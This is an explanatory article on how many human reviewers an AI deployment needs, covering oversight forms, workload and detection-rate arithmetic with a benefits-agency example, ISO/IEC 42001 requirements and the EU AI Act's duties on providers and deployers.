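# Human oversight staffing for AI systems: deciding how many reviewers a deployment needs

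## What human oversight is and why its size matters

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system, check its outputs and can correct, override or stop it. Organisations rely on it where a wrong output could harm someone, such as when software reads brain scans, drafts decisions on welfare benefits, rejects credit card applications or drives taxis. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require it. The provider supplies the AI system and builds in the means to intervene. The deployer uses the system and usually employs the reviewers, the people whose job includes checking its outputs or proposed actions.

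Human oversight of AI systems is meant to reduce risk. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a research seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity and judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to name the people, train them and give them a place in its structure, which makes oversight a staffing matter. Two deployers can both say that a human checks the system, but if one has a single reviewer for a thousand decisions a day and the other has thirty, the people affected by those decisions get very different protection.

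### The main forms

Human oversight takes the most labour when a person must approve each output before it takes effect. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence gives the example of refusing a social security benefit, which a system may propose but a human must validate before it takes effect. Suppose an agency's system drafts 1,000 benefit decisions a day, and a proper check takes twelve minutes. A reviewer with six hours a day for checking could handle 30 cases, so approving every decision would take 34 reviewers. If 300 of the decisions were refusals and only those needed approval, ten reviewers would be enough.

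In live monitoring, a person watches the system and can step in, but the system carries on if nobody does. The Commission's example is a stop button in a driverless car. The number of people needed depends on how many machines run at once and how many one person can watch, whether or not anything goes wrong. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis, so a fleet of 3,000 would need at least 1,000 officers on duty. The American robotaxi company Waymo has a fleet of that size and about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Those agents do a different job. They answer questions from the cars instead of watching them continuously, and the driving software may reject their advice.

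*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares approval to a gate and monitoring to a switch. With a gate, the system acts only if a human agrees. With a switch, it acts unless a human objects within a short time, though the two screens may look similar. When there are too few reviewers, a gate creates a visible backlog, while a switch lets cases through unexamined, with no backlog to reveal the shortage. However, a growing queue at a gate also puts pressure on reviewers to approve cases without proper review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each decision the strongest and slowest control, and one that decays into rubber-stamping when volume rises.

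Checking a sample afterwards takes far less staff time, since the deployer chooses how much to check. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a setting in which tutors periodically read the logs of students' chats with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. The imaginary agency could check five per cent of its decisions with two reviewers. But as Baum and Laux point out, this kind of review corrects the system's future behaviour only after the decision under review has taken effect.

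When review happens on appeal, the people affected choose which cases a human sees. In the Commission's example, a bank's system may refuse a credit card immediately, as long as a human can review the refusal later. The workload depends on how many people appeal, and it can be very large. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million content moderation decisions through online platforms' own complaint channels in about two years under the EU's Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. The reversal rate doesn't measure how often the platforms are wrong overall, because people mostly contest decisions they think are mistaken, and errors that nobody contests stay in force. Appeals also tend to take a long time to review. If the benefits agency received 30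 a day and each took an hour, it would need five reviewers, more than it needs for the sample of 50.

People can also set limits in advance. The Commission mentions a driverless car that must stop when visibility is too poor for its sensors. Such a rule needs no reviewer when it applies, so it is useful where events move too fast for anyone to react, as in emergency braking. Somebody still has to check how the rule works in practice and revise it. Most deployers will want a mixture of oversight methods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends choosing the mixture according to the stakes and reserving approval of individual decisions for high-value cases and those involving vulnerable people.

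### Single cases, whole systems and rules

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of human oversight of AI systems. Real-time overseers deal with single cases, like a radiologist who corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic overseers watch performance over many cases, like a system designer who notices that a model's behaviour is drifting and retrains it. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts, like a hospital compliance officer who may order retraining after reviewing patient reports.

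Only the real-time layer has to grow roughly in proportion to the caseload. A hospital that doubles its scans needs about twice as much radiologist time to check them, but the work of tracking drift or compliance depends more on how many systems the hospital runs and how often they change. Cutting radiologist time to avoid this growth would be a mistake, because someone who reads aggregate figures learns of harm to an individual patient late, if ever. However, a radiologist who sees one report at a time is unlikely to notice that the system does worse for one group of patients than for another.

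The layers describe roles, and one person may fill several. A radiologist, for example, may use the diagnostic tool, override it and report a pattern of mistakes to the people who maintain it. Assigning a second overseer also does not always add a second check. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that it would be unclear which of two formally designated overseers was responsible for what.

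Sources disagree about whether the person who approves each output is an overseer. The Commission listed prior approval among the forms of human oversight, and most deployers would too. Baum and Laux argue that someone whose approval the process needs in order to run is part of that process, and that oversight in the proper sense means standing outside it, prepared and able to intervene. They accept that one person can do both jobs, but warn of conflicts of interest and lost distance, and suggest an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer to compensate. For a staffing plan, this means that a case worker who uses the AI tool to process files does not automatically count as its reviewer too.

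### Four conditions for effective oversight

A reviewer in the right position can still achieve nothing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

- Causal power: the person can change the outcome. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the assessment and report problems to the provider. A stop button that does not work gives only the appearance of power.
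- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep rules this out, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could use the override to push down applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly.

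The number of staff most directly affects epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer with a few seconds per case cannot learn all the relevant facts, and an exhausted reviewer stops trying. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to epistemic access and, in extreme cases, to causal power, since a reviewer may not be able to press an override that is available for only a split second. Otherwise, causal power depends on the system's design and the authority the organisation grants, so hiring more reviewers cannot make up for a missing override.

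Fitting intentions depend on staffing less directly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict, and separating them takes another person. Tedium also weakens intentions. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to oversee the AI grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this approach ineffective and frustrating.

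More reviewers are not always better, even leaving cost aside, because someone who watches a fleet of vehicles in which nothing ever happens may lose self-control from having too little to do. The four conditions also do not determine how many reviewers are needed. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because the answer depends on the setting. A deployer can use their scheme to see why an arrangement fails, but has to work out the number of people from the workload and from measurement.

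### Nominal oversight and automation bias

Nominal oversight exists on paper but does not reliably change wrong outputs. A reviewer signs every decision, but the decisions would have been the same without the signature. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for language model applications, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do, or when the output is so fluent that it seems to need no questioning.

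*Humanwashing* (2026) criticises organisations' habit of promising a "human in the loop" without saying what the human does, and argues that rules which exempted systems with some human role gave organisations a reason to be vague. People in such a role can be worse off than if nobody had appointed them, because they are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even a diligent reviewer who has seen 500 correct outputs in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too, and turns to other work that seems more pressing. The bias is therefore especially likely with systems that perform well, and their rare errors get the least attention. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog,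 describes another cause. The machine's suggestion frames the available choices before the reviewer has formed a view, so even someone who means to judge the case afresh starts from the machine's answer.

Automation bias is a habit of mind, whereas nominal oversight is a failure of the whole arrangement. Automation bias can make oversight nominal, but so can a manager who discourages overrides, even when reviewers are alert. The two problems also call for different remedies. Adding staff relieves an overloaded team, but it does much less against automation bias if the new reviewers also see the machine's answer first.

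### From the need for oversight to evidence that it works

Before deciding how many reviewers to employ, a deployer has to decide whether the system needs human oversight at all, given what its errors could do. If it does, the deployer must then decide which cases go to a person, since reviewers cannot correct decisions they never see. The share of cases sent to a person is the referral rate. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

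Then comes the time per case. Confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes a moment, to borrow an example from the EDPS, while judging whether it shows a traffic offence takes longer. Volume and time together set the minimum capacity, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that one output takes at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. For the benefits agency that approves everything, V is 1,000 and L is 0.2 hours, so it needs 200 hours a day. Its 34 reviewers supply 204. With 20 reviewers it would have 120 hours, and would have to refer fewer cases, slow the system down, hire, or let each check shrink from twelve minutes to about seven. Shorter checks are the easiest to drift into, because nobody has to decide on them. *Flow-by-Flow* treats oversight as nominal once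 demand persistently exceeds capacity, and expects this to happen often, since hiring and training cannot keep pace with the growth of AI output. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends fixing a maximum load per reviewer beforehand. When the load goes over it, the system has to slow down or pause its less important work, or the deployer has to add reviewers.

Even with enough hours, reviewers may miss errors. The detection rate, d, is the share of the wrong outputs they review that they correct. If they review V outputs in a period and each has a probability p of being wrong, they correct Vpd errors on average and miss Vp(1 − d). Suppose that five per cent of the agency's 1,000 daily decisions, or 50, are wrong. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, reviewers correct 40 and miss 10. If staff cuts and hurried checks lower the rate to 40 per cent, they correct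 20 and miss 30.

The agency's managers, however, see only the corrections, which have fallen by half. They cannot tell from this whether the AI system has improved or reviewers are missing more errors. To find out, the agency needs a count of errors that does not depend on what reviewers notice. One way to get it is to place seeded errors, outputs that it knows to be wrong, in the ordinary queue. If it plants 50 in a month and reviewers correct 20, the detection rate is about 40 per cent.

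## How ISO/IEC 42001 and related standards decide whether oversight is needed

ISO/IEC 42001, in full *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI can adopt it. Each organisation decides which of its AI systems need human oversight, because the standard does not list them. It assesses how each system could affect people, uses that assessment to make the decision, and records the decision with its reasons.

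### How a management system standard works

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs part of its business, including who is responsible, how it plans and how it corrects mistakes. A product standard instead sets requirements for the product itself, such as how much weight a ladder must hold. *Managing AI*, a summary of the 2023 draft by the law firm CMS, compares ISO/IEC 42001 with the older standards ISO 9000 for quality and ISO 27001 for information security.

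The organisation first decides which activities its management system will cover. For those activities, it sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assesses its AI systems against them, and chooses controls for the risks it will not accept. ISO defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, so a reviewer is a control, just as a password is. Annex A of the standard lists reference controls, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing each one. For example, B.9.3 contains the guidance for control A.9.3.

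Organisations do not have to use every control in Annex A, and they may add their own. But they must write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls they consider necessary and justifies what they included and left out. An organisation can decide against human oversight for a translation tool, for example, and still conform if its assessment supports the decision.

An outside certification body can then audit the organisation and issue a certificate. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, advises organisations to use a certifier registered with their national accreditation body. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the requirements and reports any nonconformity, meaning a requirement the organisation has not fulfilled. The certificate covers only the chosen scope. A bank could in principle certify its management of a customer service chatbot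 and leave out its credit-scoring model. A customer would have to read the scope statement to notice the omission.

### From impact assessment to a need for oversight

The main input to the decision is the AI system impact assessment, which clause 6.1.4 requires and the controls under A.5 set out in more detail. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing a system's impacts on individuals, groups and societies. This matters for staffing because a system can harm people without harming the organisation that uses it. An agency that wrongly refuses a benefit loses little and may save money, while the claimant may be unable to pay the rent. If the agency counted only its own losses, it would have little reason to pay for a reviewer.

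Davies notes that the assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For example, a provider may sell a hiring tool as an aid to shortlisting, but busy recruiters are likely to let it reject people. According to CMS, the guidance in the 2023 draft suggests that organisations also decide who performs the assessment and whether its result can trigger reviews and approvals. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is a separate guide to how and when to carry out such assessments and how to document them.

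Control A.9.3 requires objectives for the responsible use of AI, and its guidance, B.9.3, deals most directly with whether people should check a system. The organisation should determine which stages of the system's life cycle need human oversight. The options include reviewers who check outputs and can override them, and any oversight the system's instructions require for acceptable use. The organisation should also consider whether automated decisions are appropriate at all for the purpose. According to the guidance, the impact assessment can help determine whether oversight is needed.

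NIST, the US standards agency, compared the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 with its own AI Risk Management Framework. The tasks it matched with B.9.3 include defining people's roles in overseeing AI, documenting how people will use and oversee a system's outputs, and deciding whether deployment should proceed. The last task is easy to skip because an organisation that has already bought a system tends to ask how many reviewers it needs, even though the assessment may suggest leaving the decision to people instead of the system.

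Organisations should therefore consider the cost of oversight when deciding whether to buy an AI system. The guidance on A.9.2 (processes for responsible use), as reproduced by the consultancy AvISO, gives required approvals and the cost of ongoing monitoring as examples of what to consider before using a system. If a tool would save four salaries but need five reviewers, the organisation should know this before signing the contract.

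Control A.9.4 requires the organisation to use a system in line with its intended uses and accompanying documentation. According to the control's guidance, which AvISO also reproduces, deployment can need specific resources, including those needed to "ensure that human oversight is applied as required". The provider's documentation can therefore create a staffing need for the deployer. If the instructions for a scan-reading tool require a radiologist to confirm every finding, a hospital that lets the tool report alone is using it contrary to its documentation, however accurate the tool is. Under the same guidance, a deployer that follows the instructions but is still concerned about the effect on people should raise the concern internally and with the supplier.

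### What the standard requires about staff

Once an organisation has decided that a system needs oversight, clause 7.1 requires it to determine and provide the necessary resources. Clause 5.1 makes top management responsible for ensuring those resources are available, so a head of department who promises a review step but gets no budget for it can cite that clause. NIST matches clause 7.1 with a task in its own framework that calls for considering the resources needed to manage AI risks alongside workable non-AI alternatives.

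Clause 7.2 requires organisations to ensure that people are competent to do their work and, as Davies explains, to keep evidence of it. ISO/IEC 42001 defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". For a reviewer, the intended result is that wrong outputs get corrected, so a certificate for attending a training course is weak evidence. A record of how the reviewer handled test cases would be better.

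Control A.4.6 requires the organisation to document the human resources it uses across a system's life, and their competences. According to AvISO's reproduction, the guidance lists "roles related to human oversight of AI systems" beside data scientists and specialists in safety, security and privacy. It also notes that different stages can need different people. A hospital might want several senior radiologists while it tests a new tool and a different mix once the tool is in routine use. However, the control does not cover how many cases each person handles or how long a case takes.

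The main clauses and the controls use "shall", which marks a requirement, while the guidance in Annex B mostly uses "should" and "can". An organisation therefore doesn't automatically break a rule if its impact assessment shows severe harm and it still appoints no reviewer, but it must be able to justify that decision by its own risk criteria.

### Matching the form of oversight to the risk

Those criteria come from the organisation's leadership. ISO/IEC's *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (2022), known as ISO/IEC 38507, is guidance for governing bodies such as boards of directors. Under this guidance, a board cannot delegate its accountability for decisions made through AI. It should oversee the extent of automation and give major consideration to the possibility that a system moves from presenting options to carrying them out with no human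 involved. "Oversight" in this document mostly means the board's monitoring of how the organisation carries out its policies, so a company can provide it without employing anyone to check individual outputs.

ISO/IEC 38507 lists several factors that change how much oversight AI warrants, including the system's purpose, the type of AI, its potential benefit, the new risks it brings and the organisation's role in the supply chain, but it gives no weights or thresholds. Among the benefits of AI, it lists fewer errors in work where people have to watch continuously for rare anomalies, with security guards as the example. This should concern anyone who plans to rely on reviewers, because a reviewer of an accurate AI system also has to watch for rare errors.

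*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) offers a more definite method. The organisation describes the situation in which it will use the AI and assesses the risk, which determines the form of oversight. High-risk and medium-risk uses need a human in the loop, who takes part in decisions as they are made. For example, a researcher would check the patients whom an AI system selects for a clinical trial. Low-risk uses need a human on the loop, who monitors the system and steps in when something goes wrong. A third form, human in command, keeps final authority with people, especially in sensitive or critical situations.

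This is quick to apply and easy to explain to a board, but the categories can be hard to distinguish. In the example of human in command, a researcher approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions for a clinical trial. That role is much like that of the researcher in the loop who checks the selection of patients. Sector is also an unreliable guide to risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić call finance highly sensitive, yet they give financial fraud detection as an example of a use that needs only monitoring. Classifying each decision is safer, since fraud measures include both blocking a card for an hour and closing an account. A staffing plan should also describe the reviewer's task instead of relying on the category label.

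Their example of low risk is an AI system that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials. It flags reports it cannot handle, such as those where it is unclear whether the effect was serious, and a person deals with them. But if the system confidently files a serious reaction as non-serious, it raises no flag and nobody looks. The low risk rating therefore depends on the system correctly identifying which cases are low risk. A small random check of unflagged reports would test that assumption and take a modest amount of staff time.

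A high risk rating also does not establish that a human reviewer will help. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that review causes delay, which may be harmful in a medical emergency. If a high-risk decision has to happen within two seconds, a safe automatic fallback, or not using AI, is more suitable than a reviewer. The method could be improved by asking, after the risk rating, whether a person has time to act and whether that person has any information the system lacks.

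### A worked example

The benefits agency from earlier uses an AI system to draft 1,000 decisions a day, 300 of them refusals. It has not yet decided who should check the drafts. It follows the steps in the draft of ISO/IEC 42005. According to NIST's list, these include allocating responsibilities, recording and reporting, approval, and monitoring and review. The head of claims leads the assessment, and a director who is not responsible for the project's savings approves it.

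The assessment finds three main impacts. A wrongful refusal can leave a household without money for food or rent, and an appeal takes months. A wrongful award costs the agency money and may leave the claimant with a debt to repay, but nobody goes hungry in the meantime. People with irregular earnings may receive more wrongful refusals than others, because the system was trained on fewer records like theirs.

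Under the agency's risk criteria, a person must examine every refusal, but awards can go unreviewed if the agency tracks how many are wrong. The agency therefore requires a reviewer to approve every refusal and has reviewers check five per cent of the 700 daily awards, or 35. The refusals take 60 hours a day, which requires ten reviewers. The awards take another seven hours, which raises the number to twelve, before allowing for leave or busy days. An analyst also compares refusal rates between groups every month to look for the pattern in irregular earnings.

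The agency then writes down the reviewer's role:

| Item | What the agency records | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the role | Severe harm from wrongful refusals | Impact assessment, A.5 |
| Task | Approve, change or return every drafted refusal; check 35 awards a day | Objectives for responsible use, A.9.3 |
| Authority | Change a decision without a manager's consent; ask for the system to be paused | Guidance in B.9.3 |
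| Competence | Knowledge of benefit rules and the system's known weaknesses, shown on test files | Clause 7.2 and A.4.6 |
| Staff | Twelve reviewers on duty | Clause 7.1; the number is the agency's own |
| Pace | Twelve minutes a case, at most 30 cases a day | The agency's own |
| When to think again | A new version of the system, or a marked change in the share of refusals | Review of the impact assessment |

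The standard leads the agency to consider every row except the pace, but the agency sets the two numerical rows using its own judgement. The twelve-minute figure is the most important in the table and has the least support. The agency could improve it by timing experienced staff on a few dozen files, including some difficult ones.

### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor who visits the agency can confirm that an impact assessment exists, that it covers the people affected, and that the decision to review refusals follows from it. The auditor can also confirm that the reviewers exist, that they have the authority the documents give them, and that there is evidence of their competence. Finally, the auditor can compare the agency's own figures. If only four reviewers are on duty, they supply 24 hours of review a day, but the refusals need 60. The standard contains no ratio, but this is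 still a nonconformity because the agency is not providing the resources it determined it needed.

Suppose, however, that a second agency with the same system has planned for two reviewers from the start. Together they have twelve hours a day for 300 refusals, or 2.4 minutes each, which matches the time for a check given in the agency's documents. The auditor may doubt that anyone can read a benefit file in that time, and can ask what the figure is based on, but no clause sets a minimum, so both agencies could obtain the same certificate.

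A persistent auditor could also turn to clause 6.1.1, which requires the organisation to plan how to evaluate the effectiveness of its actions against risks. According to a note to the definition of "control" in ISO/IEC 42001, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". An organisation that relies on reviewers should therefore have some way of finding out whether their reviews are effective. But the organisation also chooses what to measure, as Davies points out. It might count the cases reviewed per day, and the second agency would score very well on that measure because each of its reviewers gets through 150.

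An auditor therefore cannot conclude from conformity alone that there are enough reviewers, that they catch errors, or that another organisation would have accepted the same risk. Anyone who relies on a certificate should ask for the impact assessment and workload figures behind it.

### For and against leaving the numbers open

The best argument for flexibility is that no single caseload limit could suit all the hospitals, banks, shops and software firms to which ISO/IEC 42001 applies. A limit of 30 cases a day suits benefit files but would be far too low for checking whether photographs show a car, and too high for complicated tumours. A limit low enough for the hardest work would make easy work needlessly expensive, and organisations doing the hardest work would treat a higher limit as permission to assign that many cases. AI also changes faster than standards do. A limit set in December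 2023 would have suited the systems of that time, but not necessarily later ones. ISO/IEC 38507 had already warned in 2022 that automated learning systems were changing faster than human compliance controls, and that the gap was growing.

Flexibility also lets organisations assign reviewers to the systems that need them. If every AI system needed a reviewer, a company would have to pay someone to check its spam filter, probably with money taken from something more useful.

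However, the organisation that pays for the reviewers also sets the boundary, the risk criteria, the time per case and the measures of success, so it has a financial reason to be lenient on each. Halving both the time per case and the number of cases reviewed cuts the number of reviewers needed by three quarters. Davies calls the standard "light on detail" and thinks this will suit organisations developing their own frameworks, but not those looking for a complete template. Those looking for a template are probably the ones that most need guidance on staffing.

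A documented role may also reassure people more than it should, since the oversight can still be nominal. The EDPS warns organisations not to use a human in the process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that checklists are simple to audit but may not show whether oversight reduces risk.

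The standards are more open to criticism for not requiring evidence than for not setting numbers. A standard could leave the caseload open and still require each organisation to measure its detection rate, for instance with seeded errors, and to explain why the result is good enough. The second agency would then have to show what its reviewers catch in 2.4 minutes. The audit guidance in *Human review*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, covers part of this. It suggests logging reviewers' decisions, including what they considered and when they challenged or overrode the system, and testing the review process on a sample of decisions. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) outlines a maturity model for the supervision of AI. Such models grade an organisation by stages, so they could distinguish the two agencies where a certificate does not. Measurement also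 takes reviewers' time, and a small firm with a harmless system should be able to do without it, but that time is easy to justify where an error can make someone lose their home.

### Newer standards and drafts

Europe's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 does not resolve these questions. The European standards organisation CEN approved it as a European Standard on 13 March 2026 without changing the text. Standards bodies in 34 countries must give it national status and withdraw conflicting standards by September 2026, and Slovenia published its edition in May. A certificate still does not prove compliance with the EU's AI Act. The British standards body BSI (2026) presents ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for the whole organisation. It presents a different, product-focused draft, prEN 18286, as the route to a presumption of conformity with the Act's rules on quality management.

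ISO/IEC is preparing a standard on human oversight. ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers human control and monitoring of AI systems in all types of organisation. It extends an earlier technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems. National bodies began voting on the draft on 24 November 2025, and public comment in Germany closed on 16 February 2026. German and Serbian catalogues still list it as a draft. Because it offers guidance, it would not by itself require any level of staffing, but deployers could use it to design a review process.

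The European draft prEN 18229-3 goes further in form, since it contains requirements as well as guidance. BSI released the British version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment on 30 July 2026. The draft is the third part of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. According to the CEN/CENELEC abstract, it applies to every sector and is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Its main audience is therefore providers, who design the override button and write the instructions. Deployers, who hire the reviewers, will be affected mostly through those instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act calls for oversight measures in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

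## What laws and regulators require of the people who oversee AI

Where the law requires human oversight, reviewers usually have to understand the system, know the subject and have the power to change the result. Hardly any law sets the number of reviewers or the time they spend on a case, so deployers usually have to work these out themselves.

### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

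The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The rest are listed in Annex III, which covers uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. The listed uses include sorting CVs, scoring people's credit and evaluating their eligibility for public benefits. The benefits agency from the earlier examples would therefore have to follow these rules if it were in the EU.

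In the European Commission's current text, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the provider of a benefits system might show the claimant's evidence beside each draft decision and also instruct the agency to have a person approve every refusal.

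According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

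The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI regulator, summarises this division by saying that the provider supplies the measures and the deployer implements them. Each depends on the other, because a skilled reviewer can do little with a system that gives no reasons, and a well-designed screen doesn't help a reviewer who has no time to read it. The provider's instructions can also make a caseload limit binding. If they allowed each reviewer at most 30 files a day, the deployer would have to comply, although the Act itself contains no such limit. But providers have a commercial reason to leave such a limit out, because a tool that needs ten reviewers is harder to sell than one that needs two.

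Deployers may also underestimate what Article 26 requires. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough, though a chart that shows who has the role doesn't establish whether that person can evaluate the output. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the Act, says authority is the condition deployers most often fail to meet, and argues that a reviewer lacks it if a manager reviews each override as an exception. That seems too strict, since some reviewers override correct outputs and a manager needs to notice. But if the manager examines only overrides, reviewers learn that agreeing with the system is the safe choice. Examining a sample of approvals as well would avoid this.

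### Adding a reviewer does not change the risk class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid these duties by having a person sign off the system's outputs. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, and adding a human to the process does not change that purpose. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which stays high-risk even if a human resources manager signs off the final hire.

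Human involvement can still matter indirectly. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list if it meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
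- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

What people do with the system can help show that one of these conditions applies. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that the draft exempts software that extracts information from CVs but treats tools that score or rank applicants as high-risk. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption.

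The guidelines will not be binding even after the Commission adopts a final version. But their reasoning is hard to fault, because if a reviewer's signature could lower a system's risk class, the rules on what reviewers need would not apply to the systems with the weakest reviewers.

### Whether "support" includes time and colleagues

Article 26(2) mentions "necessary support" without defining it. The phrase could mean technical help and a manager's backing. It could also mean enough hours and colleagues to do the work, in which case understaffing would break the law.

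The wording favours the broader meaning, because "necessary" support is whatever a reviewer needs to oversee the system effectively. A reviewer who has 2.4 minutes for a file that takes twelve cannot do that, even if they are competent, trained and authorised.

However, Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities. EU drafters have also been more explicit about staffing elsewhere. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a code for providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots. Measure 8.2 of the code requires appropriate resources for the people responsible for managing systemic risk, including human resources, money, information and computing power. Someone could argue that Article 26 would also have mentioned staff numbers if its drafters had meant to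 include them.

Neither objection is very strong. The freedom in Article 26(3) is for implementing the oversight measures the provider has specified, so a deployer may decide how to organise the work but may not leave it undone. The code is a separate document about risk managers, so its wording is weak evidence of what an article about overseers means. The better reading is that necessary support includes enough time for each review, and enough colleagues when one person cannot do all the work.

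Even so, an authority would face the same difficulty as an auditor under ISO/IEC 42001. It could easily show that an agency falls short of its own workload figures, but it would have to prove that the planned time per case is too short before objecting to the plan itself.

### Two people for some biometric identifications

The AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only in Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification. These systems compare a person's face or other bodily features with a database, typically at a distance and without the person's active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

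According to the recital that law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people can come from one or more organisations and one of them can be the person operating the system, so they do not have to be specialists from an independent body.

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border forces are likely to be among the main users of the technology, so this exception could remove much of the rule's effect. However, when police use such a system on recorded material to search for a suspect, Article 26(10) still forbids any decision that has an adverse legal effect and is based solely on the system's output.

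Suppose a stadium, in a country that permits it, compares visitors' faces with a list of banned fans and gets 200 possible matches a day. If each check takes three minutes, checking every match once takes ten hours a day and checking every match twice takes 20. If each reviewer spends six hours a day checking, the second check raises the number of reviewers needed from two to four. But the rule only sets how many people must confirm each match, not how many matches each person can review. The stadium could give all 200 to the same two people, allow them 30 seconds for each and still have two confirmations per match.

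The benefit depends on what "separately" means in practice. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm only 4 per cent. But two people who look at the same blurred image will often make the same mistake, and the second may trust the first. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person reviews the first one's decision, from a parallel check, in which neither knows what the other decided. The parallel check is preferable here because it removes at least one cause of shared mistakes.

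### When the duties start

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, moved the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The regulation's reasons for the changes include delays in preparing standards and national supervision. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared by then. It covers quality management, so providers still had no finished standard for human oversight.

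The amendment did not change the wording of Article 26(2), but it weakened Article 4, which already applies to AI systems of every risk class. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. A deployer of a high-risk system should not rely on this looser wording when it trains reviewers, because from December 2027 Article 26(2) will require reviewers to have the competence their task demands.

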